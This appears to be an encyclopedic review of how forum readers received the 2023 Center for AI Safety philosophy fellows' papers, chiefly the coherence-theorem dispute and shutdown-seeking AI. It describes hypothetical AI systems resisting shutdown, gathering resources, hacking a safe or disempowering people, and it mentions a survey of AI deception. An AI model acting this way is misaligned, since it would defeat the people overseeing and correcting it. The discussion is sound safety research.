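# How alignment researchers received the Center for AI Safety philosophy fellows' work on AI risk

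## The fellowship, its papers and the forums that judged them

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It is part of AI safety, which aims to prevent AI from doing serious harm, including human extinction. People in both fields started arguing about very capable machines long before anyone could build one, so much of their reasoning was abstract. They asked what goals such a machine would have and whether it would resist being switched off. Questions like these overlap with decision theory and ethics, and in 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building nonprofit, paid about a dozen academic philosophers to work on them for seven months.

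The philosophers posted drafts on public forums and asked for comments. They got many, some from alignment researchers, meaning people who work on alignment independently or in AI laboratories, nonprofits and universities. Readers disagreed about the papers' value, partly because they disagreed about what philosophy can do for people who train models.

### What the Center wanted from philosophers

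In September 2022, *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022) offered philosophy PhD students and postdoctoral researchers a $60,000 grant, student fees and a housing stipend to work on conceptual problems from January to August 2023, though some of the eventual fellows already held professorships. An organiser explained in the comments that the work was full-time and that fellows would have to keep unrelated research for their free time. A commenter pointed the organisers to an existing list of alignment problems for philosophers, and they promised to look at it. Forum users had therefore been sorting through the philosophy of alignment before the fellows arrived.

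Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation whose focus areas include risks from advanced AI, recommended $1,433,000 for the project. Good Ventures, in *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes*, dates the award to February 2023. The money also paid for a workshop on adversarial robustness (how well models withstand inputs designed to make them fail) and for prizes in safety competitions at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference. Twelve grants of $60,000 to the philosophers would come to $720,000, about half the total, not counting fees and housing.

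The Center for AI Safety argued for hiring philosophers on the grounds that the concepts of AI safety were "still nebulous, imprecise, and ill-defined", as in most young fields, and that philosophers were particularly well suited to clarifying them, according to its *About Us*. The Center named Nick Bostrom, Peter Railton and David Chalmers as philosophers who had already helped the field. Its *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* says that fellows would find an unclear concept in the safety literature, break the problem down using conceptual analysis and the relevant philosophy, and publish the result to inform strategy. The research was meant to produce new conceptual frameworks "to guide technical research".

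That last phrase implies a different test from the one philosophy journals use. A framework guides technical research only if someone who trains or tests models does something differently because of it, while a journal's referees judge whether an argument is sound and new to the discipline.

The Center also wanted to get more academic philosophers working on AI safety, and writing that serves this aim is addressed to them rather than to alignment researchers. In a paper on switching AI systems off, Thornley, one of the fellows, grants that the problem is more one of engineering than of philosophy, then gives philosophers and decision theorists reasons to consider it anyway. Alignment researchers don't need persuading and may find these preliminaries slow. The programme had at least some success in recruiting philosophers. Thornley, who signs forum posts as EJT, had worked mostly on the moral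 importance of future generations, and later wrote that the work would from then on be mostly about AI.

Thirteen guest speakers addressed the fellows. Four came from machine learning: Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley and David Krueger of Cambridge. The rest were mostly philosophers, including Hilary Greaves, Shelly Kagan and Lara Buchak. The fellows therefore had some contact with people who study trained systems, though hearing a guest lecture is very different from working in the field.

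### The ideas under dispute

Most of the arguments rest on a standard model of choice. Let p(o|a) be the probability that an action a leads to an outcome o, and let u(o) be a number for how much the agent values that outcome. The expected utility of the action is then

EU(a) = Σ p(o|a) × u(o),

the sum running over all possible outcomes. Take a delivery robot that values each delivered parcel at one point. A slow road gets six parcels through for certain, for an expected utility of 6. A fast road gets ten through with a probability of 0.7 and none otherwise, for an expected utility of 7. The robot takes the fast road, and if the odds there dropped to one in two it would take the slow one. An expected-utility maximizer is any agent whose choices fit this description, whether or not it does the sums.

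In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley, posting as EJT, sets out the coherence argument, the usual case for expecting an advanced AI to act as an expected-utility maximizer. According to this argument, an AI that did not act this way would pursue dominated strategies, which leave it worse off by its own preferences than another strategy it could have chosen. A sufficiently advanced AI, the argument goes, would not do that.

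Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many different final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?* (2023), illustrates it with a superintelligent agent that might want to calculate digits of pi, or to put the Nike logo on the face of the Moon. The agent would do better at either of these unrelated goals if it stayed switched on and had plenty of energy and computing power. Bostrom lists five such means: self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources.

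Self-preservation leads to the shutdown problem, which Thornley defines as the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The standard example is a robot sent for coffee. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024) repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The robot therefore has a reason to stop people from pressing the button, even though nobody gave it a goal of self-preservation. The definition also rules out causing the press, because a robot that preferred to be shut down might misbehave until its owner pressed the button.

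Together, these ideas make a case for alarm: advanced AI will maximize expected utility, nearly any utility function will give it reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, and nobody knows how to build a useful agent without that tendency.

### The papers

The fellowship papers, which the fellows wrote during the programme or as a direct result of it, address different parts of this case. Thornley argues against its first step and Gallow against its second. Goldstein and Robinson, in *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2023), and Goldstein, in *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI* (2023), look for designs to which the conclusion would not apply. An AI is corrigible if it tends to let people correct, change or shut it down. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem* (2023), ask how many superintelligences to expect.

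D'Alessandro's *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (2024) examines the hope that an AI with the right moral rules would be safe. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein wrote about language agents, which are programs that call a language model repeatedly and store their goals, plans and memories as readable text. They entered that paper in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy. Peter Park, Goldstein and others surveyed cases of deception by AI systems. The dates below come from the Center; some refer to drafts and others to journal articles.

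| Date in 2023 | Authors | Paper | Claim or question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February | Thornley | *There are no coherence theorems* | No theorem shows that agents must maximize expected utility or else be liable to dominated strategies |
| 12 May | Goldstein | *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI* | An AI that looks beyond its current utility function could let people change its goals |
| 23 May | Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein | *The Polarity Problem* | Will one superintelligence shape the future, or several? |
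| 27 May | D'Alessandro | *Is Deontological AI Safe?* | A reliably safe AI is a better choice than an apparently moral one |
| 31 May | Goldstein and Robinson | *Shutdown-Seeking AI* | Developers should build AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down |
| 14 June | Gallow | *Instrumental Convergence?* | Instrumental reasoning gives at best weak support for expecting catastrophe |
| 2 August | Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini | *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* | Agents with goals written in plain language are safer than agents trained on a reward |
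| 28 August | Park, Goldstein and others | *AI Deception* | AI systems already deceive, and there are technical and policy remedies |
| 24 October | Thornley | *The Shutdown Problem: Three Theorems* | Theorems make precise why the shutdown problem is hard |

The table leaves out much of the fellows' output. The Center for AI Safety first reported 18 papers, then 21 in its year-end newsletter, *AISN #28* (2023). Its dated news list names 13 papers and drafts, including a defence of absolute constraints on AI behaviour and a study by Jacqueline Harding of what it means for a language model to represent something. As Harding's study shows, the fellows did not write only about idealised agents.

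Several papers also changed after forum users read them, so a complaint from May 2023 may not apply to the finished article. Gallow's became *Instrumental Divergence*, D'Alessandro's came out in *Philosophical Studies* in June 2024, and *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) came out a year after its draft.

### The forums

LessWrong is a public discussion site with long posts on reasoning and AI. The Alignment Forum, a smaller site for alignment research, opened in 2018 and shares LessWrong's software and database. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement of people trying to work out how to do the most good.

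Every post on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, according to *Welcome and FAQ*. Under the rules in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, anyone could comment on the LessWrong copy, while only members could comment on the Alignment Forum itself; members can also promote a good LessWrong comment to the smaller site. Readers vote posts and comments up or down. The running total, karma, comes in two versions, one from both sites together and one specific to Alignment Forum members. MIRI's *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018) gives the reason for this arrangement: established researchers would have room for high-level discussion, and newcomers could still take part and learn. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on alignment.)

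The fellows were newcomers. In several drafts they thank "Dan", evidently the Center's founder Dan Hendrycks, for help posting to the Alignment Forum. The Center gathered the midpoint drafts there in a series, *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*, whose stated purpose was to elicit feedback. On a forum, readers whom no editor has chosen can start criticizing a post within the hour. The author can answer in the same thread, and a reader with more to say can write a separate post, which the site lists under the original.

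By 2023, the forums held much of the literature on AI risk, which helps explain why someone would take arguments about human extinction there before a journal. Thornley's appendix quotes fourteen sources for the claim about coherence theorems, and only two of them, both by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, are conventional papers. The others are mostly forum posts, reference pages and written-up conversations. One of the posts is by Rohin Shah, who later spoke to the fellows. A post also needs no referee and reaches interested readers the same day, which probably mattered a good deal while the subject had few journals or departments of its own.

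The drawback is that an outsider cannot find the precedents by searching journals. The fellows seem to have known this. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein asked readers for pointers to related work they had not cited. When D'Alessandro was shown an earlier discussion of similar ideas, he replied that he had been fairly confident one existed and would incorporate it. Forum writers, in turn, sometimes missed relevant work in philosophy. D'Alessandro urged those who wanted to build AI ethics around personal boundaries to read the philosophers who had discussed the matter since Robert Nozick in the 1970s, so that they would not repeat that work.

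### Three verdicts and the evidence for them

Some readers said the papers made loose arguments precise and exposed mistakes in them. Others objected that people on the forums had discussed the same ideas years before. Another complaint was that the philosophers reasoned about imaginary agents and paid too little attention to how people build and run machine-learning systems.

One commenter on the draft about shutdown-seeking AI expressed more than one of these views, dismissing the proposal as one made before and then asking what it would mean for a swarm of AutoGPT processes to shut "itself" off. (AutoGPT is a hobbyist program that runs a language model repeatedly to pursue a task.) Praise also met with disagreement. Under the EA Forum copy of *There are no coherence theorems*, one commenter enjoyed seeing a confident writer caught in a mistake, "if this post is right", and another replied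 that the post seemed wrong.

Comments like these are the most plentiful evidence of how people received the papers. They record first reactions, often hasty ones; the commenter who thought Thornley was wrong admitted to being too busy to give details. Votes are weaker evidence. On LessWrong's page of posts about *Coherence Arguments*, Thornley's post has 158 points, the same as "Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities" by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. Yudkowsky's post is one of those that Thornley says make the error. Readers have evidently upvoted both sides of the argument, and the scores don't show which side they believed.

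A reply by post takes more work and usually engages with the argument itself. *Let's look for coherence theorems*, posted in May 2023, does so from its title onwards. Citations are easier to count but harder to interpret, since an author may cite a paper only to show awareness of it, and fellows cite each other. LessWrong lists fifteen later posts and comments that link to the draft on shutdown-seeking AI. Eight of these are by Thornley, who posted four texts on two forums each.

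Experiments that use a fellow's idea are the most direct evidence of whether the fellowship met the Center's aim of guiding technical research, because researchers have to turn the idea into a training procedure and test it. They are also the rarest kind of evidence. The clearest example is *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, by Thornley and co-authors. Experiments by outsiders would be stronger evidence, since Thornley invented the idea that the paper tests.

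Readers often cannot tell from a thread whether a commenter is an alignment researcher, a former one or an interested programmer. Anyone with an account can write on LessWrong, often under a pseudonym, and moderators have admitted people to the Alignment Forum for good comments as well as for known research. One commenter who sent Goldstein detailed corrections on corrigibility was by then working almost full-time on AI policy.

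Long threads are not representative samples of opinion either, because people who object have more reason to write than people who agree, and a few of them can fill a page. Thornley's post drew 136 comments on LessWrong, but a good part of the early discussion is an exchange between Thornley and one critic, who had copied the opening objection over from the EA Forum.

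## The case that the papers added precision: the dispute over coherence theorems

*There are no coherence theorems* has the best claim among the fellowship papers to have made a loose argument exact. Thornley says that writers on AI risk have misreported well-known mathematics for more than a decade, and anyone can check this by looking up the theorems. Most of his critics accepted his account of what the individual theorems establish. They either denied that people had made the mistake, thought it made little difference, or tried to supply the missing proof themselves.

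### The argument before Thornley

Omohundro seems to have been the first to claim that an agent is open to exploitation unless it maximizes expected utility. In 2007 he offered to derive the standard theorem on expected utility from an agent's lack of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. The main statement of the idea on the forums is Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, which describes someone whose preferences among cities run in a circle, and who therefore wastes a lot of time on taxi rides. The argument rules out only preferences that have the traveller paying to go round in circles, so it leaves open whether Berkeley is better than San Francisco. Yudkowsky then presents it as one instance of "a large family of coherence theorems".

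Later writers repeated the claim with varying care. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, states it only for some situations and allows that those situations may never arise. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, takes the argument from Omohundro and Yudkowsky and restates it in terms of trade, where someone could offer such an agent a series of deals that guarantees it loses something it values. Bales, a philosopher working separately from Thornley, also concludes that the argument fails.

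Thornley doesn't dispute here that advanced AI will avoid dominated strategies, only that any theorem shows that this requires maximizing expected utility.

### What the theorems establish

The best-known candidate is the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which are options whose outcomes may depend on chance. Write X ≽ Y when an agent likes X at least as much as Y, and X ≻ Y when it strictly prefers X. The agent is an expected-utility maximizer if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

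- Completeness: for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z for any probability p strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same third option into both doesn't reverse the preference.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

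An agent that fails any of these conditions is not an expected-utility maximizer. But the theorem does not involve trades, losses or dominated strategies, so it gives no reason to think such an agent will come to harm. Thornley finds that the other results cited on the forums also fall short, for different reasons.

| Result | What it establishes | What the coherence argument still lacks |
|---|---|---|
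| Savage's theorem and the Bolker-Jeffrey theorem | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit expected-utility maximization | Any link to dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent will accept bets that guarantee a loss if and only if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability, or it updates them in the wrong way | Any constraint on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms have the structure of probabilities | Any constraint on preferences, or link to dominated strategies |
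| Complete class theorem | A policy for acting on observations avoids domination if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probability distribution that rules out no possible circumstances | A reason to expect complete and transitive preferences, which the theorem takes for granted |

The complete class theorem comes closest to supporting the coherence argument because it connects domination with expected utility. If advanced AI systems were certain to have complete and transitive preferences, the theorem would establish most of what the argument requires.

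A defender might use money-pump arguments to justify the four conditions, and the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives one for each in a 2022 book. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. If the argument for completeness fails, the other three rest on an unsupported assumption, and an agent with incomplete preferences isn't an expected-utility maximizer anyway.

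### Two ways of having no preference

Completeness can seem too trivial to need an argument, because an agent offered X or Y has to choose something. If it always chooses X, it prefers X, and if its choice varies, it must be indifferent between them.

Thornley replies that an agent can lack a preference in two ways. One is indifference, where any improvement to one option, however small, makes the agent prefer it. For example, an agent may not care which of two pots it gets when each holds ten dollars. If one pot then gains a dollar, the agent will want that pot, and if it loses a dollar instead, the agent will want the other.

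Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. This is a preferential gap rather than indifference, because someone indifferent between the two would take the egg with the dollar. Completeness rules out preferential gaps, so anyone who expects advanced AI to have complete preferences needs a reason to think it won't have such gaps.

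### The money pump and the way out

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested the money pump that Thornley examines. Let A be the egg, A− the egg minus a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A−, but has a preferential gap between B and each of the other two.

The agent holds A and knows from the start that it can swap A for B and then B for A−. Its preferences don't rule out either swap, since it doesn't prefer A to B or B to A−. But making both swaps is a dominated strategy, because the agent ends up with the egg less a dollar when it could have kept the egg and the dollar.

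However, the agent's preferences permit these swaps without requiring either. Thornley proposes that an agent should never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up A for B must then refuse A−, because it likes A− less than A. Refusing leaves it no worse off by its own preferences, because it keeps B and prefers neither A nor A− to B.

Thornley proves that the policy will never make an agent act against its preferences, on three assumptions: the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices and plan around them. Suppose the agent turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The policy could make it act against its preferences only by ruling out B, as worse than A, and leaving C, which is worse than B. By transitivity, C would then be worse than A too. Since both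 B and C would be worse than A, an agent that foresaw this choice would have kept A.

Gustafsson's more elaborate money pump is meant to leave the agent no choice. It relies on the principle that only the part of a decision tree still ahead bears on whether a choice is rational. Taking A− over B is then rational whatever the agent gave up earlier, so the mistake must be the first swap. Gustafsson derives from this a rule that an agent should take A rather than go on to a choice between A− and B, and the rule leads the agent into a new trap. Thornley answers that Gustafsson is arguing about what rationality requires, whereas the coherence argument is a prediction about machines. The prediction holds only if advanced AI systems in fact ignore what they turned down earlier, and a system that follows Thornley's policy does not. This distinction seems right, and a decision theorist is well placed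 to notice it.

Thornley did have to repair the policy after a commenter raised a counterexample. The commenter imagined an agent that turns down X for a better gamble, Y, and gets a poor outcome. If someone then offers it a slightly worse version of X that is still better than what it has, the original policy forbids the trade because the agent once turned down X. Thornley accepted the point and restricted the policy to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved since the agent turned down the earlier option. This lets the agent make the trade. It may still end up with less than it could have had, but Thornley attributed that to bad luck, which he thought gave the agent no reason to revise its preferences.

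### The quarrel over the title

Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind LessWrong, thought the title of Thornley's post was plainly wrong, because the theorems exist and bear on whether agents act coherently. He understood a coherence theorem loosely, as a proof that an agent following certain principles will have a certain property. He compared the post to one titled "There are no voting impossibility theorems", whose author would define the term narrowly, observe that the assumptions of Arrow's theorem don't always hold, and then accuse everyone who ever used the phrase of an error. He thought people who work on voting theory would have good reason to be annoyed by such a post.

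Habryka also doubted that the cited authors had claimed so much. Grace had allowed that the damaging situations might never arise. One can imagine a very powerful AI that meets all four conditions except in some tiny matter that never comes up. It wouldn't strictly be an expected-utility maximizer, but that wouldn't reassure anyone worried about AI risk.

Thornley agreed that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is a coherence theorem on Habryka's definition, but he maintained that the premise of the coherence argument is false whatever the theorems are called. He apologized for having been unclear about how weak a claim he was denying, which was only that every agent that isn't an expected-utility maximizer will pursue a dominated strategy in *some* possible situation. Grace's caveat that the situation might not arise doesn't address his argument that for some agents there is no such situation.

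Rohin Shah, whose own post Thornley had quoted, argued on the EA Forum that any English summary of a theorem leaves out some of its conditions, so an author who omits completeness hasn't necessarily made a mistake. He thought Thornley would accept the statement that an agent with complete, transitive preferences that avoids dominated strategies must be an expected-utility maximizer, and Thornley did. Shah concluded that they agreed on the facts and differed only over whether people had been making a major error. He also thought he had made the point about completeness years earlier, in different words.

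The quotations in Thornley's appendix support him better than Habryka allowed. Omohundro states without qualification that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid vulnerabilities. Yudkowsky writes that if behaviour doesn't fit expected utilities, we ought to be able to find a dominated strategy behind it. Neither quoted passage mentions completeness. Some of the other quotations are vaguer, and two come from reference pages with notices that their quality hasn't been reviewed. So several prominent authors did make the claim, though Thornley's title made the error sound simpler and more general than it was.

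Some readers who disliked the title praised the post itself. One agreed with Habryka that the title was pedantic and possibly inaccurate, but found the post "thought-provoking, easy to follow, and well written". Another wished Thornley had left out the accusations but considered his case against completeness a decent contribution. A third thought much of the discussion of coherence had been "really sloppy" and welcomed the separation of the mathematics from the claim about how an agent must behave, which was the kind of work the Center for AI Safety had hired philosophers to do.

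### Yudkowsky's attempted proof

Yudkowsky tried to refute the post by supplying a theorem. For transitivity, he described an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and charged it a penny for each trade. After three trades, it has the good it started with and three fewer pennies. For completeness, he proposed that when the agent can't compare two goods, they be swapped in whichever direction helps to complete a money pump. The agent shouldn't object, since it has no preference either way. Having argued for both conditions, he applied the complete class theorem and declared Thornley's thesis false by counterexample.

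Thornley answered each step. The circular trades show only that preferences must not form a loop, and transitivity requires more. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C has no loop, yet it violates transitivity. He finds the same mistake in Omohundro. On completeness, an agent that follows his policy *will* object to any swap that would leave it with something worse than it has already turned down.

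Yudkowsky then asked how any of this avoided the complete class theorem. Thornley explained that the theorem's proof depends on completeness. The proof treats a policy as a point in space, with one coordinate for the utility it yields in each possible set of circumstances. If no available policy beats it, a hyperplane (a flat surface) separates the available policies from those that would be better, and the tilt of the hyperplane gives the probabilities for which the policy maximizes expected utility. Without completeness, there is no single utility number to use as a coordinate, so the proof can't construct the point or the hyperplane needed to derive those probabilities.

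This didn't satisfy Yudkowsky, who wanted an example of a powerful agent, able to steer the future, that escaped both the theorem and domination. He asked Thornley to describe what it would do, given a couple of different inputs. He argued that the theorem could also be said not to apply to a rock, because a rock has no preferences, and that this would hardly refute the theorem. Thornley replied that a rock is the wrong comparison, since one can treat it as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete. For an example, he returned to A, A− and B and invited Yudkowsky to imagine the agent as powerful as he liked. Thornley correctly expected that Yudkowsky would find this too abstract.

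Yudkowsky's request was fair. Thornley's example proves that such preferences are possible, but it doesn't show what it would be like to deal with a capable machine that had many of them. Habryka had asked for much the same thing. Other commenters suggested that an AI might need too much computation to work out a preference between every pair of options, or that it might copy human values, including their gaps. They also suggested that developers might train a system to do nothing in unfamiliar situations.

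One participant objected that an agent can be dominated by passing up free money as well as by losing it. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* gives the example of a system that refuses to trade a mushroom for a pepper and also refuses to trade a pepper for two mushrooms. If it had accepted both trades, it would have gained a mushroom. So a system that nobody can pump for resources may still lack a utility function, and to show that it has one, one has to assume that it doesn't pass up certain gains. Thornley had noticed the same problem in an earlier proposal by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, under which an agent trades only for things it strictly prefers. That agent is safe from the egg-and-album pump, but if it is offered a swap of A for B and then B for an improved A, it refuses the first trade and misses the improvement.

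### Whether anyone could see the gaps

Charlie Steiner granted that Thornley's agent might have incomplete preferences internally and remember what it had turned down. But he argued that, from the outside, it would seem to value equally whichever options it happened to consider first. After it had run for a long time, its behaviour would look like that of an agent with complete preferences. Thornley called these great points and said that he was still working out his view.

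Lucius Bushnaq returned to the post after seeing people cite it elsewhere, and explained why he thought it failed. He argued that decision theory treats agents as black boxes and is concerned only with whether some utility function describes what they do, so it makes no difference whether an agent decides in advance or as it goes along.

According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Decision Theory*, whether preferences must be complete depends on what one means by preference. Completeness follows automatically if preferences are just choices and the agent has to choose, but it is open to doubt if they are attitudes, such as judgments that one thing is better than another. Most philosophers take preferences to be attitudes, while many economists take them to be choices. One might conclude that Thornley and Bushnaq were merely using the word "preference" differently.

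Thornley's reply to Bushnaq shows that the coherence argument can't predict how an agent will behave until someone specifies what the agent has preferences about. Suppose an agent pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If it cares about flavours, it is wasting money and might stop. If it cares about sequences of trades, it may be getting exactly what it wants. Once the objects of its preferences are specified, an observer can detect gaps in those preferences from the agent's choices. For example, suppose an agent always picks A over A−, but picks at random between A and B and between A− and B. A utility function that represented these choices would need u(A) > u(A−) and also u(A) = u(B) = u(A−), which is impossible.

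The argument continued in the exchanges collected on LessWrong as *All of EJT's Comments + Replies*. Jeremy Gillen still considered the agent indistinguishable from one with complete preferences. He was thinking of a single run of behaviour, for which he could always find a utility function that would have produced the same actions. Thornley was thinking of how the agent would choose across many separate situations. Both are correct about their own case, but Thornley's is more useful for predicting what a machine will do next, because a utility function fitted afterwards to a single history can be almost anything.

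Thornley did concede part of Steiner's point. If having a preference means reliably choosing one thing over another, then adopting the policy amounts to forming new preferences. And an agent that had made a wide enough variety of decisions would have to act as if its preferences were complete. But he added that this might take a very long time or never happen. An agent that once chose A over B must afterwards choose A over a worsened version of B, but it can still lack a preference between A and B.

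### Agents that cannot see the trades coming

Thornley himself raised the most consequential doubt about his argument. A commenter had built a money pump for an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, with a preferential gap between A and C. When offered A or C, the agent sometimes takes C. It then pays a penny to trade C for B and another to trade B for A. It ends up with A minus two pennies, when it could have chosen A at the start and paid nothing.

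Thornley answered that an agent that knew the trades in advance would see where C led and take A at the outset. But he added that he had become less convinced that it was reasonable to assume advanced AI would have this knowledge. Without that assumption, he said, the money pump seems to work, so perhaps there is reason to expect such systems to have transitive preferences after all. He was tentative because he knew of opposing considerations, which Bales was discussing in a paper then in progress.

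The admission does less damage to Thornley's case on completeness. In the example of the egg and the album, the agent doesn't need foresight because it only has to remember that it gave up A. Foresight guarantees that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences. Without it, an agent could find that every remaining option is worse than the one it turned down. Thornley also noted that complete preferences don't protect an agent from surprises. If an agent passes up A because it expects an improved version, and is then offered only two worse versions, it loses out even if its preferences are complete.

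The commenter then asked what theorem might hold for agents whose preferences are transitive but incomplete, and suggested that such an agent might behave as though it rolled a die to pick one of several utility functions and followed it. The agent would prefer X to Y when every function ranks X higher, and have a preferential gap when the functions disagree. Thornley liked the conjecture and said it roughly matched a published theorem. The thread thus arrived at something like a coherence theorem, with a set of utility functions in place of one. *Let's look for coherence theorems* later continued the search.

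Wentworth and David Lorell revived the case for completeness in June 2023. Their *Why Not Subagents?* argued that an agent with incomplete preferences could have an incentive to complete them. Gillen later made a related argument to Thornley, that an agent which might meet any of a wide variety of trades should settle its preferences beforehand or risk pursuing a dominated strategy. For example, an agent might be able to keep A or swap it for B, and swapping would bring some chance of a later offer of an improved A. Gillen thought that keeping A was a mistake, because he counted a strategy as dominated if another did at least as well in every chance outcome and better in some.

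But if the later offer never comes, the agent that swapped is left with B, which isn't at least as good as A, because the agent neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Thornley argued that keeping A is a dominated strategy only if the agent prefers the gamble as a whole, and in that case it would take the gamble. Gillen thanked him and wrote that he had been "accidentally sometimes equivocating" between preferential gaps and indifference. He still suspected that some further assumption would rescue the argument, and he felt that he would regret being stuck with A. But an informed critic had made the confusion that Thornley wrote his post to remove, and gave it up when Thornley spelled out the definitions. Sami Petersen, who has worked with Thornley, has also written a formal case for incomplete preferences.

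### What people claim for coherence now

Thornley meant to refute the idea that a powerful agent that starts out different will later turn into an expected-utility maximizer in order to avoid dominated strategies. He did not argue that expected-utility maximizers are unlikely. One commenter suggested that they may be a simple and natural kind of agent, so people who try to build the most powerful agent they can, without understanding it well, will probably get something close to one. Thornley thought that a view like this could well be right. The distinction matters to anyone who hopes to design an agent with preferential gaps and have it keep them.

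In June 2024 a LessWrong user who had joined after the original debate posted *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?*, calling Thornley's post "thorough and thought-provoking" and asking what the arguments still proved. Wentworth and Lorell later offered a toy coherence theorem. The discussion of it, collected in *All of keith_wynroe's Comments + Replies*, shows how far some researchers' views had moved. keith_wynroe complained that people cite theorems to show that AI will maximize utility but, when told that any system maximizes *some* utility function, fall back on claims about resources that the theorems don't support.

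Wentworth replied that this probably came from an older view of his, which he didn't think was wrong but no longer used as his main frame. He now said that a system that exerts a lot of control over distant parts of the world, for instance by making and carrying out long-term plans, must approximately maximize a utility function over those distant things. He used utility maximization mainly because it makes various problems easy to illustrate, and said the problems usually remain without it. Steven Byrnes preferred to drop the theorems from the opening claim. He suggested starting with the claim that systems that act on preferences about the distant future are scary, and then discussing whether anyone is likely to build them.

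Byrnes also pointed out that the toy theorem rules out behavior only when there are several routes to a final state and some waste effort. If there is only one route to each final state, whatever a system does is the best way of getting to wherever it ends up. keith_wynroe further objected that an agent can have preferences about future states without maximizing any particular resource in them, because its preferences may rank some states and leave others unranked. This objection is again about completeness, although the argument no longer involves money pumps.

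The older habit of assuming expected utility also survives. According to *The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, LessWrong's debates about decision theory are almost entirely about what to suppose when weighing an action. How to score a gamble is a separate question, and the predominant answer, which the post calls "mostly implicit", has been to take the expected utility. People who assume expected utility for convenience aren't making the error that Thornley described, but they also aren't giving a reason to expect machines to maximize it.

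At the end of 2024, Thornley's post became eligible for LessWrong's annual review, which picks out posts that have held up over time. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy said she had heard many such arguments before and never found them especially useful. She thought Thornley had attacked a "weak man", a poor version of the case for expected utility. Thornley agreed with four of the points in her own version but insisted that the version he criticized had long been prominent on LessWrong. The dispute also mattered to him for a practical reason. If coherence doesn't force preferences to be complete, designers can try to use preferential gaps to keep an AI from resisting shutdown. Kosoy replied that coherence arguments, broadly understood, were a reason to be sceptical of such a design, but that it was backward to debate the arguments for the sake of the design when people could examine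 the design directly. She wanted to know, among other things, whether an agent with incomplete preferences would pass the same gaps on to a new agent it built.

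## The complaint that the ideas were old: the dispute over shutdown-seeking AI

Thornley wants an AI that neither resists nor seeks shutdown. In May 2023 Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, philosophers then working in Australia, proposed one that seeks shutdown above everything else. Several forum readers replied that the idea was old. They were right about its core, but none of them named the paper that would have proved it. Others objected that such an AI might hurt people to get itself switched off. This objection was also old, and Goldstein and Robinson had more trouble answering it.

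### The button in the safe

Developers usually try to give an AI goals that match their own. Goldstein and Robinson propose giving it a goal that is no use to anyone, and blocking that goal until the AI does what developers want. They call this "beneficial goal misalignment". Shutdown suits the purpose because it is easy to describe and, for an AI that can reach its own off-button, easy to achieve. Such an AI doesn't need to gather money or computing power first.

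Suppose developers worry that an AI will learn to hack. They give it the single goal of pressing a shutdown button, lock the button in a safe that can be opened only by cracking cryptographic codes, and offer the AI access to the button in exchange for completing tasks. As long as it can't hack, its best way to reach the button is to do the work. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and shuts itself down, and the developers find out that it had become dangerous. In another version, the developers put the shutdown procedure on a website, so that an AI that gets onto the internet shuts itself down.

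Goldstein and Robinson claim three benefits for shutdown-seeking AI. One is that shutdown is easier to specify than most goals. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, designers often reward the wrong thing. In one case, designers wanted a system to stack Lego bricks and rewarded it for the height of the bottom of one brick, so it learned to flip the brick over. Nobody knows how to write a reward for human flourishing, but a designer can put a shutdown button in the training environment and give a large reward for every press. Goldstein and Robinson admit that the AI might come to care about pressing the button rather than shutting down, and disconnect the button so it can keep pressing it.

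Goldstein and Robinson argue that a shutdown goal should also protect against what they call entrenchment. An AI that has to make at least a thousand paperclips can never be certain that it has succeeded, so it always has a reason to make more or check again, until it is competing with people for resources. An AI that has shut down can't do anything further to make sure. Before shutting down, an AI might try to disempower people in case they interfered, but Goldstein and Robinson think that simply trying to shut down would be more reliable, since people might block an AI that was trying to take over.

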